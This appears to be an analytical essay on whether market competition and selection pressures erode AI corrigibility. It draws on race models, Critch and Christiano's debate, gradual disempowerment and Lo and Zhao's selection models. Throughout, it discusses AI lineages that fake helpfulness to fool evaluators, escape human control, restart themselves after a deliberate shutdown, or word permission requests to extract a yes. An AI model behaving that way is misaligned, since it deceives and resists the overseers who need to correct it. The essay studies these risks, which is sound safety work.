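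Both models also assume clear ancestry. Gardner's derivation of the Price equation assigns each member of the new generation to exactly one parent, but AI agents don't always have just one. Suppose Firm B builds a new product on Firm A's openly released weights and leaves out the permission step. If the product counts as Firm A's successor, the lost deference is a change in transmission. If it counts as Firm B's, the loss is mostly selection, because Firm B has gained another successor.

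*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) addresses this problem by allowing partial descent, and notes that the original equation is not always straightforward to apply outside biology. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* nevertheless applies the equation to work that many people edit in turn, where selection and transmission usually act together. The choice of ancestry can affect whether competition or training appears responsible for the average agent's corrigibility, but not how corrigible that agent is.

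### How long a generation lasts

A generation in the share model is the time it takes for a difference in payoff to change how many successors each system has. No one has measured this for AI agents, and the answer makes an enormous difference:

| Length of a generation | 99% to 50% at s = 0.05 | 99% to 50% at s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 90 years | 21 years |
| Four months | 30 years | 7 years |
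| One month | 7.5 years | 21 months |
| One week | 21 months | 5 months |

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the time they take. This is right only if each generation is a full round of competition. A firm that updates its agent weekly has 52 versions a year, but if its customers renew their contracts annually, they can leave only once a year. A 5% annual handicap spread over those versions is about 0.1% per week, so deferring systems would still take 90 years to lose their majority.

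A lineage can change before customers respond. If Firm A trains a new version every month, the lineage in the drift model leaves the basin in five months, when yearly contracts have barely begun to change the firm's market share. Frank makes the general point that the more rounds of change occur within groups for each round of selection between them, the more the changes within groups dominate. This could equally favour corrigibility if the monthly training mostly repaired faults.

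*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares selection with learning in a population whose environment suddenly changes. Only one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. If the others can also learn, closing a tenth of the gap between their behaviour and the right one each generation and passing on the result, the same recovery takes about 22 generations. In the long run, learning is faster than selection if the fraction of the gap it closes each generation exceeds roughly the growth advantage that selection acts on, which is 8% in this example.

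A population can also look stable after conditions have turned against deference. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that become aligned while people penalise self-directed actions. When the environment stops favouring alignment, the mix of systems doesn't change immediately. If developers no longer had to pay for harm from tomorrow, nearly all agents might still defer next year, but we could infer little from that about their eventual share.

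### Harm that nobody can undo

An average can be a poor guide to safety if one autonomous system can do irreversible harm. Suppose there are 10,000 systems, and each autonomous one has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of causing a catastrophe. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% if 99% of the systems defer, 50% if 86% defer, and 93% if 47% defer. The 86% equilibrium, which looked like a success for repair, leaves 1,400 systems autonomous in every generation.

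These figures assume that the systems fail independently. Copies of one model share its faults, so the same unusual situation might cause all of them to fail or none. The number of different lineages would then matter more than the number of copies.

A developer also bears a smaller share of the harm when that harm is rare and very large. An expected harm of 0.10 could mean a one in a million chance of losing 100,000. If the developer could pay no more than 1,000 before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be 0.001, so L could not exceed 0.01 however strict the courts were. Deferring systems would therefore face almost the full handicap when deference is most valuable.

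Selection also can't correct a mistake that leaves no next generation. Brennan and colleagues consider the case in which a single violation ends an agent's deployment. A hard prohibition, which later experience cannot undo, prevents the violation, though a mistaken prohibition can be harmful too. They also find that a learning agent may commit violations before its overall disposition has changed, so intervening only once agents clearly prefer to act alone would be too late.

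### When deference sells

Deferring systems lose share in the share model only because they earn their developers less than autonomous ones. If customers pay 0.10 more for systems that ask first, a deferring system earns its developer 1.05 even when L is zero, compared with 1.00 for an autonomous one. Selection would then make the population more corrigible, as the basin does for each agent, and deferring systems would grow from 10% of the population to half in about 45 generations.

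Selection can even make up for bad training. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a lineage trained towards the wrong target eventually loses to one that has kept the right behaviour, because growth depends on each lineage's actual performance rather than the evaluator's score. This takes longer when the error is smaller. It also requires that causing harm slow a lineage's own growth, which in the payoff example means an L above 0.5.

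The reward for deference might instead come in bursts, after accidents. Brennan and colleagues analyze an extreme case. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and proper conduct in the other 20%. A copy that takes the wrong action leaves no successors. An individual copy does best by choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The lineage grows fastest if a fifth of its copies choose conduct.

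Real accidents are unlikely to eliminate every autonomous product. Suppose instead that a scandal halves the number of successors those products leave in one generation. Such a scandal would have to happen about once every 13 or 14 generations to cancel a steady 5% handicap, or every four and a half years if a generation lasts four months.

Higher sales help only if buyers can tell honest questions from ones worded to get a yes. Otherwise selection will raise the number of questions without making the average agent more corrigible.

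## What if the overseers themselves ask for less oversight?

An agent with an overseer-referring goal does what its overseer wants, and an overseer may want fewer questions. Competition can therefore change such an agent's behaviour without making the agent faulty. Suppose the owner of the online shop learns that a rival shop, which uses Firm B's agent, releases new features twice as fast. She tells her engineer to switch off the permission step in Firm A's agent. The agent then makes changes without asking, as an act-based agent should.

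### Handing over control, and getting it back

An agent that acts without asking may be in one of three situations. It overrides its overseer if it goes ahead after she has said no, or prevents her from intervening. The overseer makes a revocable delegation if she lets the agent act alone but can take back control without its cooperation, for example by cancelling its passwords. She makes an irrevocable delegation if she gives up that power, for example by making the agent the only holder of the passwords.

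An agent that overrides its overseer loses corrigibility. Under revocable delegation, it defers less but still accepts correction, so it remains corrigible. After an irrevocable delegation, the agent may be as willing as ever to accept correction, and a corrigible agent will hand over the passwords if the owner asks. But she now depends entirely on that willingness, and has no other way to intervene if the agent has a hidden fault or builds a less corrigible successor. The definition by Soares and colleagues also requires an agent to preserve its overseer's ability to correct it, so an agent that arranged such a handover without comment would be at fault.

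A delegation can become irrevocable without anyone choosing to make it so, even if each decision to continue it was revocable at the time. Suppose the agent writes all the shop's code for three years. In the first month, the engineer could take over in an afternoon. By the third year the engineer has left, nobody else understands the code, and taking over would close the shop for two months. The owner still has the passwords, but if the shop can survive only three weeks without sales, using them to take over would put it out of business.

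### Whether the agent should warn its overseer

Christiano's broad sense of corrigibility seems to require an agent to warn its overseer before she gives up control irrevocably. But his act-based agent would warn her only if it predicted that she would want to know. Most overseers would, but one who has heard the warning twice and is in a hurry may not want to hear it again, and the agent would then have reason to keep quiet. It might also say nothing about a gradual handover if she has never shown any interest in who understands the code.

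Harms's agent has a stronger reason to speak up, because corrigibility is its only goal. It should warn the owner even if she finds this tiresome, and suggest a version she could reverse, such as leaving a spare set of passwords with her lawyer. It should also notice the slow handover and keep the code readable for whoever might have to take over.

If she insists on an irrevocable delegation, Harms's account gives the agent reasons both to obey and to refuse. Obeying respects her current wishes but ends her control, while refusing overrides her in order to preserve her power to correct the agent. As with an order to stop keeping logs, the more consistent choice is probably to warn her and then obey, since an agent that blocks its overseer's permanent mistakes has started to decide which of her instructions count. So neither account prevents an overseer from giving up control if she understands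 the risk and thinks her competitors leave her no choice.

### Why developers might all cut corners

Developers can face the same pressure. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing for a large prize, B, which goes to the first to achieve AI supremacy in some field. A safe team needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe team skips the precautions, which saves it a cost c in each round and makes it s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. The faster team also earns a small benefit b in each round. However, an unsafe team runs a risk, p, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Someone may also detect its shortcuts in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

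When the prize is close, it outweighs the benefit and the cost of safety in each round. In one of their examples, the prize (B) is 10,000 and a safe team could win it in 100 rounds (W), while each round brings a benefit of 4 and safety costs 1. The table shows each team's expected gain per round from the prize alone, as a fraction of B/W, if unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% risk of disaster.

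| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| An unsafe team gets | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, getting 0.5 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Two unsafe teams split that payoff, getting 0.3 each. Each team therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

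Han and colleagues then simulated a population of teams that tend to copy whichever strategy pays better, with occasional mistakes and experiments. The teams do better if all of them are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe development spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because unsafe development spreads there even though the teams would do better if all of them were safe. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without any help. Below 0.33, disaster is unlikely enough that the teams do better if all of them take the risk, so rules against it would leave them worse off.

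With the same payoffs, the dilemma zone contains two different problems. At risks below 0.67, a team gains by cutting corners even if it is certain its rival won't. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team would rather stay safe if it could trust its rival to do the same, but unsafe development spreads because a team does so badly when it is the only safe one. Adding teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change the overall result when the prize is close.

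In this model, unsafe development can spread even when an unsafe team bears all the harm from its own disaster, because the winner takes everything. This also limits the earlier finding that deferring systems gain ground once a developer bears more than half of the harm its systems cause. Han and colleagues found that the result still holds if the disaster affects other teams.

The race may be less bad than the thresholds suggest, because they imply that a safe team gets none of the prize even when disaster strikes its unsafe rival. If the safe team could then finish and collect the prize, the upper threshold would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54. Firm A might lose customers to Firm B for a while but recover if it were still in business when Firm B's agents wiped somebody's records.

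When the prize is far away, steady earnings matter more than winning, and safe teams outperform unsafe ones at the same 60% risk of disaster. A company that sells database migrations is probably in this position. A company that expects the first fully automated AI researcher to settle who leads the industry may believe the prize is close, and will then act on that belief whether or not it is right.

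### Critch's story and Christiano's objection

The race model does not depend on what the AI systems want. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the same is true of some of the worst risks from AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

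In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people many cheap goods, while their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In other versions, companies automate engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves to keep up, and the ending is the same. Critch concludes that fixing a particular AI system or company may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

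Christiano objected in the comments that the companies in this story must already be failing their owners. A company whose AI systems were aligned, meaning that they tried to do what the owners wanted, would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, including drinking water. He asked Critch which decisions by an aligned chief executive would lead to the story's ending.

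Critch answered with a scenario in which a company's board of directors meets regularly with an automated chief executive, which keeps the AI's decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board finds that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Boards at competing companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

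Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. If it takes someone's property and won't give it back when asked, the lack of daily meetings is no excuse. So he expects a well-built agent to let its overseers take back control even if they don't supervise it constantly. One commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposes. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

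They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano compared an owner who reinvests 95% of their income with an economy that reinvests 99% on average. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point that competition on these terms is far too slow to push people out.

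But the owner in this example pays for human welfare out of profits, which doesn't slow the company's decisions. An overseer who reviews decisions slows them down during the race, and in a race like the one Han and colleagues describe, finishing late can lose the whole prize. Christiano's estimate is therefore much less reassuring about agents that have to ask what their owners want than about agents that already know.

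Christiano was right about the original story, in which training for productive business practices gave the companies opaque objectives. The exchange about the automated chief executive is harder to dismiss, because that AI obeyed its board and told it the truth. Christiano doubted that the market would push developers to make AI safe enough, since many buyers would be reasonably happy with systems that only appear to serve them well.

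### Whether overseers could bargain their way out

If each AI system really serves its user, the users can still try to agree on a slower race. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose this themselves, since they could all see the problem coming. Another thought that honest AI advisers would tell governments that unregulated competition was likely to kill their leaders along with everyone else. Only a few governments would need to agree, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

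*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns against leaving this problem to the AI systems. It argues that systems can fail to reach a deal even if each is aligned, and that today's developers are in a better position to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but thought that AI systems would face much the same bargaining problems as people.

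Good bargainers still need leverage, and Christiano's optimism here depends on what he has called the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could use a comparable strategy to gain about as much. They could decide later how to use it. For the assumption to hold for the shop, Firm A's agent would have to do whatever Firm B's can do, about as quickly, without losing track of what the owner wants. The owner would also have to be able to collect the gains at the end.

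Wei Dai questioned whether a corrigible agent could keep up with rival AIs. He was commenting on evhub's post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), which discusses how developers might verify that a model is corrigible in Christiano's sense. Dai argued that an agent guided by a person's short-term preferences is limited by what that person understands. People may not realise that a resource is valuable, so they won't want more of it, while a rival AI with a superhuman grasp of long-term strategy will collect it. They may also lose control without noticing, if an argument from the internet or from their own AI changes their minds.

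Firm A's agent could reduce the first problem by explaining the consequences of a decision to the owner. If she wants to delete ten years of customer emails to save on storage, the agent could tell her that a competitor would pay a lot for them. But she has to spend time listening, while a rival's agent would simply keep the emails. Explanations therefore add to the time oversight takes, and the strategy-stealing assumption is most doubtful for the agents that leave the most decisions to their overseers.

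### When institutions no longer need people

Bargaining also requires overseers who still have some power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking, and because neither can function without people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, less of that money will reach people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to represent its citizens.

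Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. For instance, citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence politicians and public opinion. They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in control.

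The argument applies to overseers because their authority often depends on someone needing them. The shop's engineer can insist on a permission step partly because the owner can't run the site without her. Once the agent does the engineer's job, the owner can ignore her objections or let her go. Later, the shop's investors may ask what the owner contributes.

Christiano's objections to Critch also apply here. People who own shares in a company with aligned AI don't need to work there to benefit from it. Christiano added that the small annual loss in his example is far less than what taxes usually transfer from people who save a lot to people who save little. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or redistribution, but expect them to have less and less say in what the economy does.

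A later post asked whether groups that preserve human values would lose out to groups that don't. A critic of the post objected more directly, arguing that if people can align superintelligent systems at all, those systems should find coordination at least as easy as any other strategy.

These objections are strongest for people who own a lot and live under a government that enforces their property rights. Most people depend mainly on wages, and Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments would keep protecting people they no longer need. But their argument doesn't show how quickly this would happen, or that voters would fail to act while they could.

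### Can a corrigible agent keep a promise?

Any deal to slow the race requires promises the other side can rely on. A reader of Christiano's 2017 essay asked whether corrigible agents could make such promises. AI systems might cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent to one another. But if Firm A's managers can override any promise their agent makes, Firm B's agent has no reason to trust Firm A's agent more than it trusts the managers.

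One way around this is to build an agent that nobody can override. The AI 2027 forecast describes a scenario in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between their countries. Its duty to the treaty takes priority over later orders or attempts to retrain it. Each government's promise to keep the treaty is credible because neither can correct the AI, but for the same reason neither could repair a mistake in the treaty or in the AI. The need for trustworthy partners could therefore favour incorrigible agents, even among people who want a safer race.

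A reply to the reader's question treated making binding agreements and delegating to an AI as separate problems. If people can make binding agreements some other way, they can still delegate to corrigible agents. For example, Firm A and Firm B could each leave a deposit with a third party. Either firm could still order its agent to stop asking permission, but it would forfeit its deposit. With the payoffs in the race table, a deposit worth more than 0.1 would make cheating unprofitable as long as the other firm kept its word, and one worth more than 0.3 would do so even if the other firm cheated. The firms would have to trust whoever held the money and decided whether a firm had broken the agreement, which is the same difficulty as making a treaty-enforcing AI answer to a court.

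At the higher risks in the dilemma zone, between 0.67 and 0.78, the firms wouldn't need a deposit, because each would keep its permission step if it knew the other was keeping its own. Corrigible agents could help by reporting truthfully whether their firm's step was still on, but only if their overseers let them share this with a competitor.

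## Under what conditions would selection favour systems that serve people?

Firms would have less need of promises if systems that serve people had a competitive advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a preprint by the economist Andrew Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao, examines when they might have one. In their model, AI lineages compete for the resources to run more copies, and people decide which copies to rescue when something goes wrong. Selection can favour serving people even though it slows a lineage down in ordinary times.

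Lo and Zhao use "alignment" to mean service to people that disadvantages the system providing it, and "autonomy" to mean a lineage's ability to recover from a failure without human help. These are not the usual meanings, so "service" and "self-restoration" are clearer names.

### Why service can work as insurance

A lineage in the model consists of many copies that share weights, data and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or gives up a fraction c of that growth to serve people, for example by doing public-health work. Each lineage has an inherited tendency to serve a certain share of the time, and its copies don't have to care about people or plan ahead.

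In each generation, there is a probability p that a shock hits every copy. The shock could be a flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Copies that can't restore themselves then survive only if people restore them. People restore a copy with probability s if it has served them and 1 − s if it hasn't. When s is 1, they restore every copy that served them and no others, and when s is 0.5, serving doesn't affect a copy's chance of being restored.

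Suppose shocks have a probability of 0.02 per generation, serving people reduces normal growth by 10%, people never make a mistake and no lineage can restore itself. Over 50 generations with one shock, a lineage that never serves grows fastest in the 49 normal generations but dies out in the shock. A lineage that always serves survives the shock but grows more slowly in normal generations. A lineage that serves a fifth of the time loses 2% of its normal growth, and a fifth of its copies survive the shock. It ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always serves and nearly eight times as large as one that serves 1% of the time.

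Serving people is therefore a form of insurance. Growth compounds across generations, so a single disastrous generation can undo many good ones, and a lineage does best by giving up a little growth to limit the damage. This is also why the lineage in the example from Brennan and colleagues did best when a fifth of its copies chose proper conduct.

Selection favours serving people only if people repair the systems that serve them more readily than others. Suppose Firm A's systems give up some growth to keep the power grid running, which helps repair crews work faster. If the crews repair Firm B's systems just as readily, Firm B gets the same benefit without giving up any growth. Lo and Zhao show that when people restore all systems alike, selection favours systems that provide no service at all, even if every lineage would die out without human help. Dependence is therefore not enough to make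 machines treat people kindly, contrary to what the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863.

### How much service selection favours

Let r = 2s − 1, which is how much more likely people are to restore a copy that served than one that didn't. Let h be a lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. If restoration is the only thing people offer and s is above 0.5, the share of service that maximises long-run growth is:

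p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of a shock and falls with the cost of service. The next term subtracts the protection copies get by mistake without serving. The last subtracts the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the formula gives these shares:

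| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | No self-restoration (h = 0) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect accuracy, service disappears once h reaches about 0.20, that is, once the lineage can do for itself only a fifth of what people can do for it. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, service disappears when accuracy falls below about 86%. Even in the best case the share can't exceed p/c, so restoration alone sustains little service when shocks are rare.

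These results also assume that copies of a lineage act independently, so some serve while others don't. If all copies do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full service or none. With the same p and c, full service then requires an accuracy of at least 99.4% if the lineage can't restore itself. If accuracy is perfect, full service requires h below about 0.006. Copies of one model have the same training and may well behave alike, so this case could be closer to reality than the one in the table.

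Rewards in normal times can promote service much more than rescue after a shock can. Suppose people give extra growth, worth a fraction B of the normal amount, to the copies they favour, and choose those copies with the same accuracy s. Selection favours full service if rB is at least c, however rare shocks are and however well the lineage can restore itself. With perfect accuracy, the reward only has to match the growth lost by serving. With 75% accuracy, it has to be twice as large, because a quarter of the copies that don't serve receive it too. Smaller rewards still help. With perfect accuracy and no self-restoration, a reward that makes up half the lost growth raises the share of service from 20% to 40%.

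Selection can favour some service to people, but not enough for them to thrive. In the model, service helps the human population grow and self-serving activity harms it, and both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, people thrive only if more than half of AI activity is service, far above the 20% in the table.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values for the cost of service, the chance of a shock and other quantities, all without self-restoration. Selection favoured some service in 7.9% of them and enough for people in only 2.4%. A reward equal to 20% of normal growth raised the 2.4% to 36%. These percentages are not forecasts, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration and nobody has a record of suitable shocks from which to estimate p. But the results do suggest that developers shouldn't count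 on rescue after shocks to keep systems helpful.

### How the conditions can fail

A lineage may find a way to protect more of its copies for the same loss of growth. With perfect accuracy and c = 0.10, giving up 1% of growth to serve people lets them rescue a tenth of its copies. If putting the same 1% into its own repair capacity would save more than a tenth, selection favours switching entirely to self-repair. The lineage then still gives up 2% of its growth for protection, but people no longer benefit.

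Service can also disappear even if AI systems get no better at restoring themselves. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each shock. When the number of copies doubles, each gets half as much help on average, so h doubles. If h starts at 0.05 with perfect accuracy, the share of service that selection favours falls from 15% to 10% after one doubling and to almost nothing after a second. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, service eventually disappears permanently. If it can't, shocks can shrink the population until human help matters again. This dilution is a problem when recovery depends on engineers' time, but much less so when one software patch can repair any number of copies.

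People may also leave careful evaluation to others. Suppose some people always identify the systems that served, while everyone else chooses at random. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-restoration, about 71% of people have to evaluate carefully before selection favours any service. Only the careful evaluators make this effort, but everyone may benefit from the resulting service. If everyone benefits equally, careful evaluators are always worse off than people who choose at random, and in the model they eventually disappear.

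If careful evaluators keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful evaluation can sustain itself once enough people do it, because more evaluation leads to more service, which makes evaluation more worthwhile. Below that number, evaluation declines. Lo and Zhao treat careful evaluation as an inherited human trait that spreads over generations, whereas customers can change their habits between contracts. A shop owner who spends a week testing agents also gets a better agent for her own shop, which gives her a private reason to test. But if her tests lead Firm A to improve its agent, rival shops benefit without doing any testing.

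### When looking helpful pays better than helping

People can also penalise systems that don't serve them, for example by denying them computing power. In a version of the model without shocks or rewards, a system loses a fraction of its growth if evaluators judge it self-serving. A lineage can respond by serving people, by spending resources to look as if it serves them, or by spending resources to spread through channels people don't control.

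Suppose really serving people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking service reduces it by 15%, escaping control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Selection favours real service only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people and take the penalty grow faster. Above it, systems that fake service grow faster, because evaluators sometimes penalise systems that really serve but never catch the ones that fake it. With a penalty of 90%, a lineage that really serves keeps 82% of its normal growth and one that fakes it keeps 85%.

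Better evaluation can widen the range of conditions that favour real service in a way that harsher penalties can't. If evaluators were wrong only 5% of the time, real service would outgrow faking even with the largest possible penalty. But if faking takes no more effort than serving, no penalty makes real service the best choice. Firm A's agent, which learned to word its questions to get a yes, is an example of faking that may take very little effort.

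The effect of penalties can also fade once they end, because selection then favours whatever behaviour the remaining rewards encourage. Suppose serving people leaves a system with 5% fewer copies per generation, and people stop distinguishing between systems. If a lineage that always serves and one that never does start out the same size, the serving lineage will be about 8% as large as the other after 50 AI generations. The decline is slower if people still restore helpful systems selectively. In three simulated cases of this kind, service averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations but eventually fell to between 20% and 48%, typically taking between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to those levels.

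People might even lose the ability to impose penalties, which requires skills that don't depend on the systems they are trying to control. Lo and Zhao model these skills as a human form of insurance against AI failures. If keeping the skills lowers people's growth by 30%, and AI fails in a tenth of human generations, selection favours keeping them only a third of the time. People can then impose only a third of the penalty that a fully independent population could, which may be too little to make systems serve them. In this model, more reliable AI weakens human control without anyone deciding to give it up.

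### When systems design their successors

All of this assumes that successors inherit their lineage's behaviour. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris drops that assumption. In his model, programs design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. The programs form a branching tree that never returns to an earlier design.

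In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its descendants. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, because a successful program may design successors that do worse. A lineage's long-run success depends on how well it keeps designing successful descendants, so people who reward today's most helpful system can't assume that its successors will be helpful too.

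Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level any program in the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself. But high fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If evaluators give computing power both for real ability and for successful deception, and the two contributions add together, evolution maximises both. Firm A's agent could then get better both at moving databases and at wording its questions to get a yes. Under the penalties that Lo and Zhao model, faking instead replaces real service.

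This result depends on real ability and deception evolving independently, so that a more capable program is no more likely to design a deceptive successor. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, merged code and strategic responses to what people do. He provisionally recommends allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the test, but they would no longer gain from deceiving human evaluators.

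That advice could backfire if applied to deference, because automated tests of finished tasks can count an agent's questions against it, and judging whether a question was honest is hard to automate.

Systems that search for improvements may also make this problem more urgent. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, another paper by Lo and Zhao, trying more variants per generation speeds up adaptation most on easy problems. If looking helpful is easier to learn than being helpful, trying more variants could favour systems that only look helpful. Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with the systems' own development.

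### What carries over to corrigibility

An AI system can serve people well without deferring to them. Firm B's agent may serve a shop very well without ever asking permission, and an AI system could run an excellent hospital while resisting every attempt to retrain it. Some of the results still apply to corrigibility, because they depend only on how much of a competitive disadvantage a trait is and how well people can detect it.

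The point about shared benefits also applies to deference. If Firm A's deferring agents make people trust all AI agents more, Firm B gains as much as Firm A. The reward condition applies too, with the growth lost by deferring in place of the growth lost by serving people. If deferring reduces a system's growth by 5% and buyers can identify deferring agents with 75% accuracy, a reward worth 10% of normal growth is enough to sustain full deference. The limits on penalties and the temptation to leave evaluation to others also apply, for the same reasons.

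The insurance argument also requires that people prefer to restore deferring systems after a shock. But a shop owner whose site has crashed may choose whichever agent can get it running fastest. She has more reason to choose Firm A's agent if the crash happened because other agents acted without asking. In that case, though, deferring agents might have avoided the damage, an advantage that Lo and Zhao leave out because shocks in their model are equally likely however systems behave.

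Corrigible systems might also be easier to restore. A system that keeps honest logs and accepts retraining gives engineers a better chance of finding and fixing a shared flaw. If so, corrigible lineages would recover better even if nobody intended to reward them. This is plausible, but the model doesn't show it, and a developer under pressure might replace a faulty system instead of repairing it.

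A partial share is also less useful for corrigibility than for service. If a fifth of a lineage's copies do public-health work, people get a fifth of the possible benefit, but if only a fifth accept shutdown, the other four fifths remain out of control. Partial deference can be reasonable when an agent asks only about the riskiest changes, but the formula doesn't identify which changes those are.

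The model by Brennan and colleagues applies more directly to deference, because its rule of conduct could be a rule to ask first. Selection in the model favours taking each action as often as people reward it in that kind of situation. If people never reward agents for acting alone on live customer data, selection favours agents that never do so, even if they often act alone elsewhere. But an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights will almost always break the rule once the task is valuable enough, even where people never reward breaking it. It would then stop deferring on the most valuable jobs, unless it had learned separately what people reward in each situation.

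Finally, an agent that can restore itself may still ask before every change, and a developer may give it automatic backups simply to make it reliable. But Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a shock, alongside power shortages and faulty weights. Recovering from a power cut shows that a system is robust, but if it restores itself after its overseers have switched it off, it is resisting correction. A corrigible lineage can have repair tools, but it must leave them unused after a deliberate shutdown. In the model, that restraint puts it at a disadvantage against lineages that restart themselves, unless people favour it enough when they decide which systems to bring back.

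## What does the evidence show about the price of oversight and the demand for autonomy?

The handicap s, the growth a system loses by deferring, has so far been an invented number. Most of the evidence for estimating it comes from programming, because companies record who wrote, checked and approved each change. People also use agents most for programming, which accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

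### Twice the output, with less human review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can question, approve or reject before the change joins the shared code. Firm A's agent waits for the engineer at a similar point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this review step at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

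The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI tools probably don't explain all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that developers wrote 1.46 times as many pull requests with the tools. That estimate doesn't come from an experiment, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

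The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that a human reviewed rose about 2.4 times, and the number that received a written comment rose about 1.7 times. Human oversight increased, but the company's code output grew faster.

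The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping human review at 89%. If each reviewer had handled as many pull requests as they did in April 2026, output would have been about a quarter lower. If each had handled no more than in early 2025, output would have been about half as large. Both estimates assume that the company could not have moved programmers from writing code to reviewing it, so they probably overstate the loss. They also measure code rather than sales.

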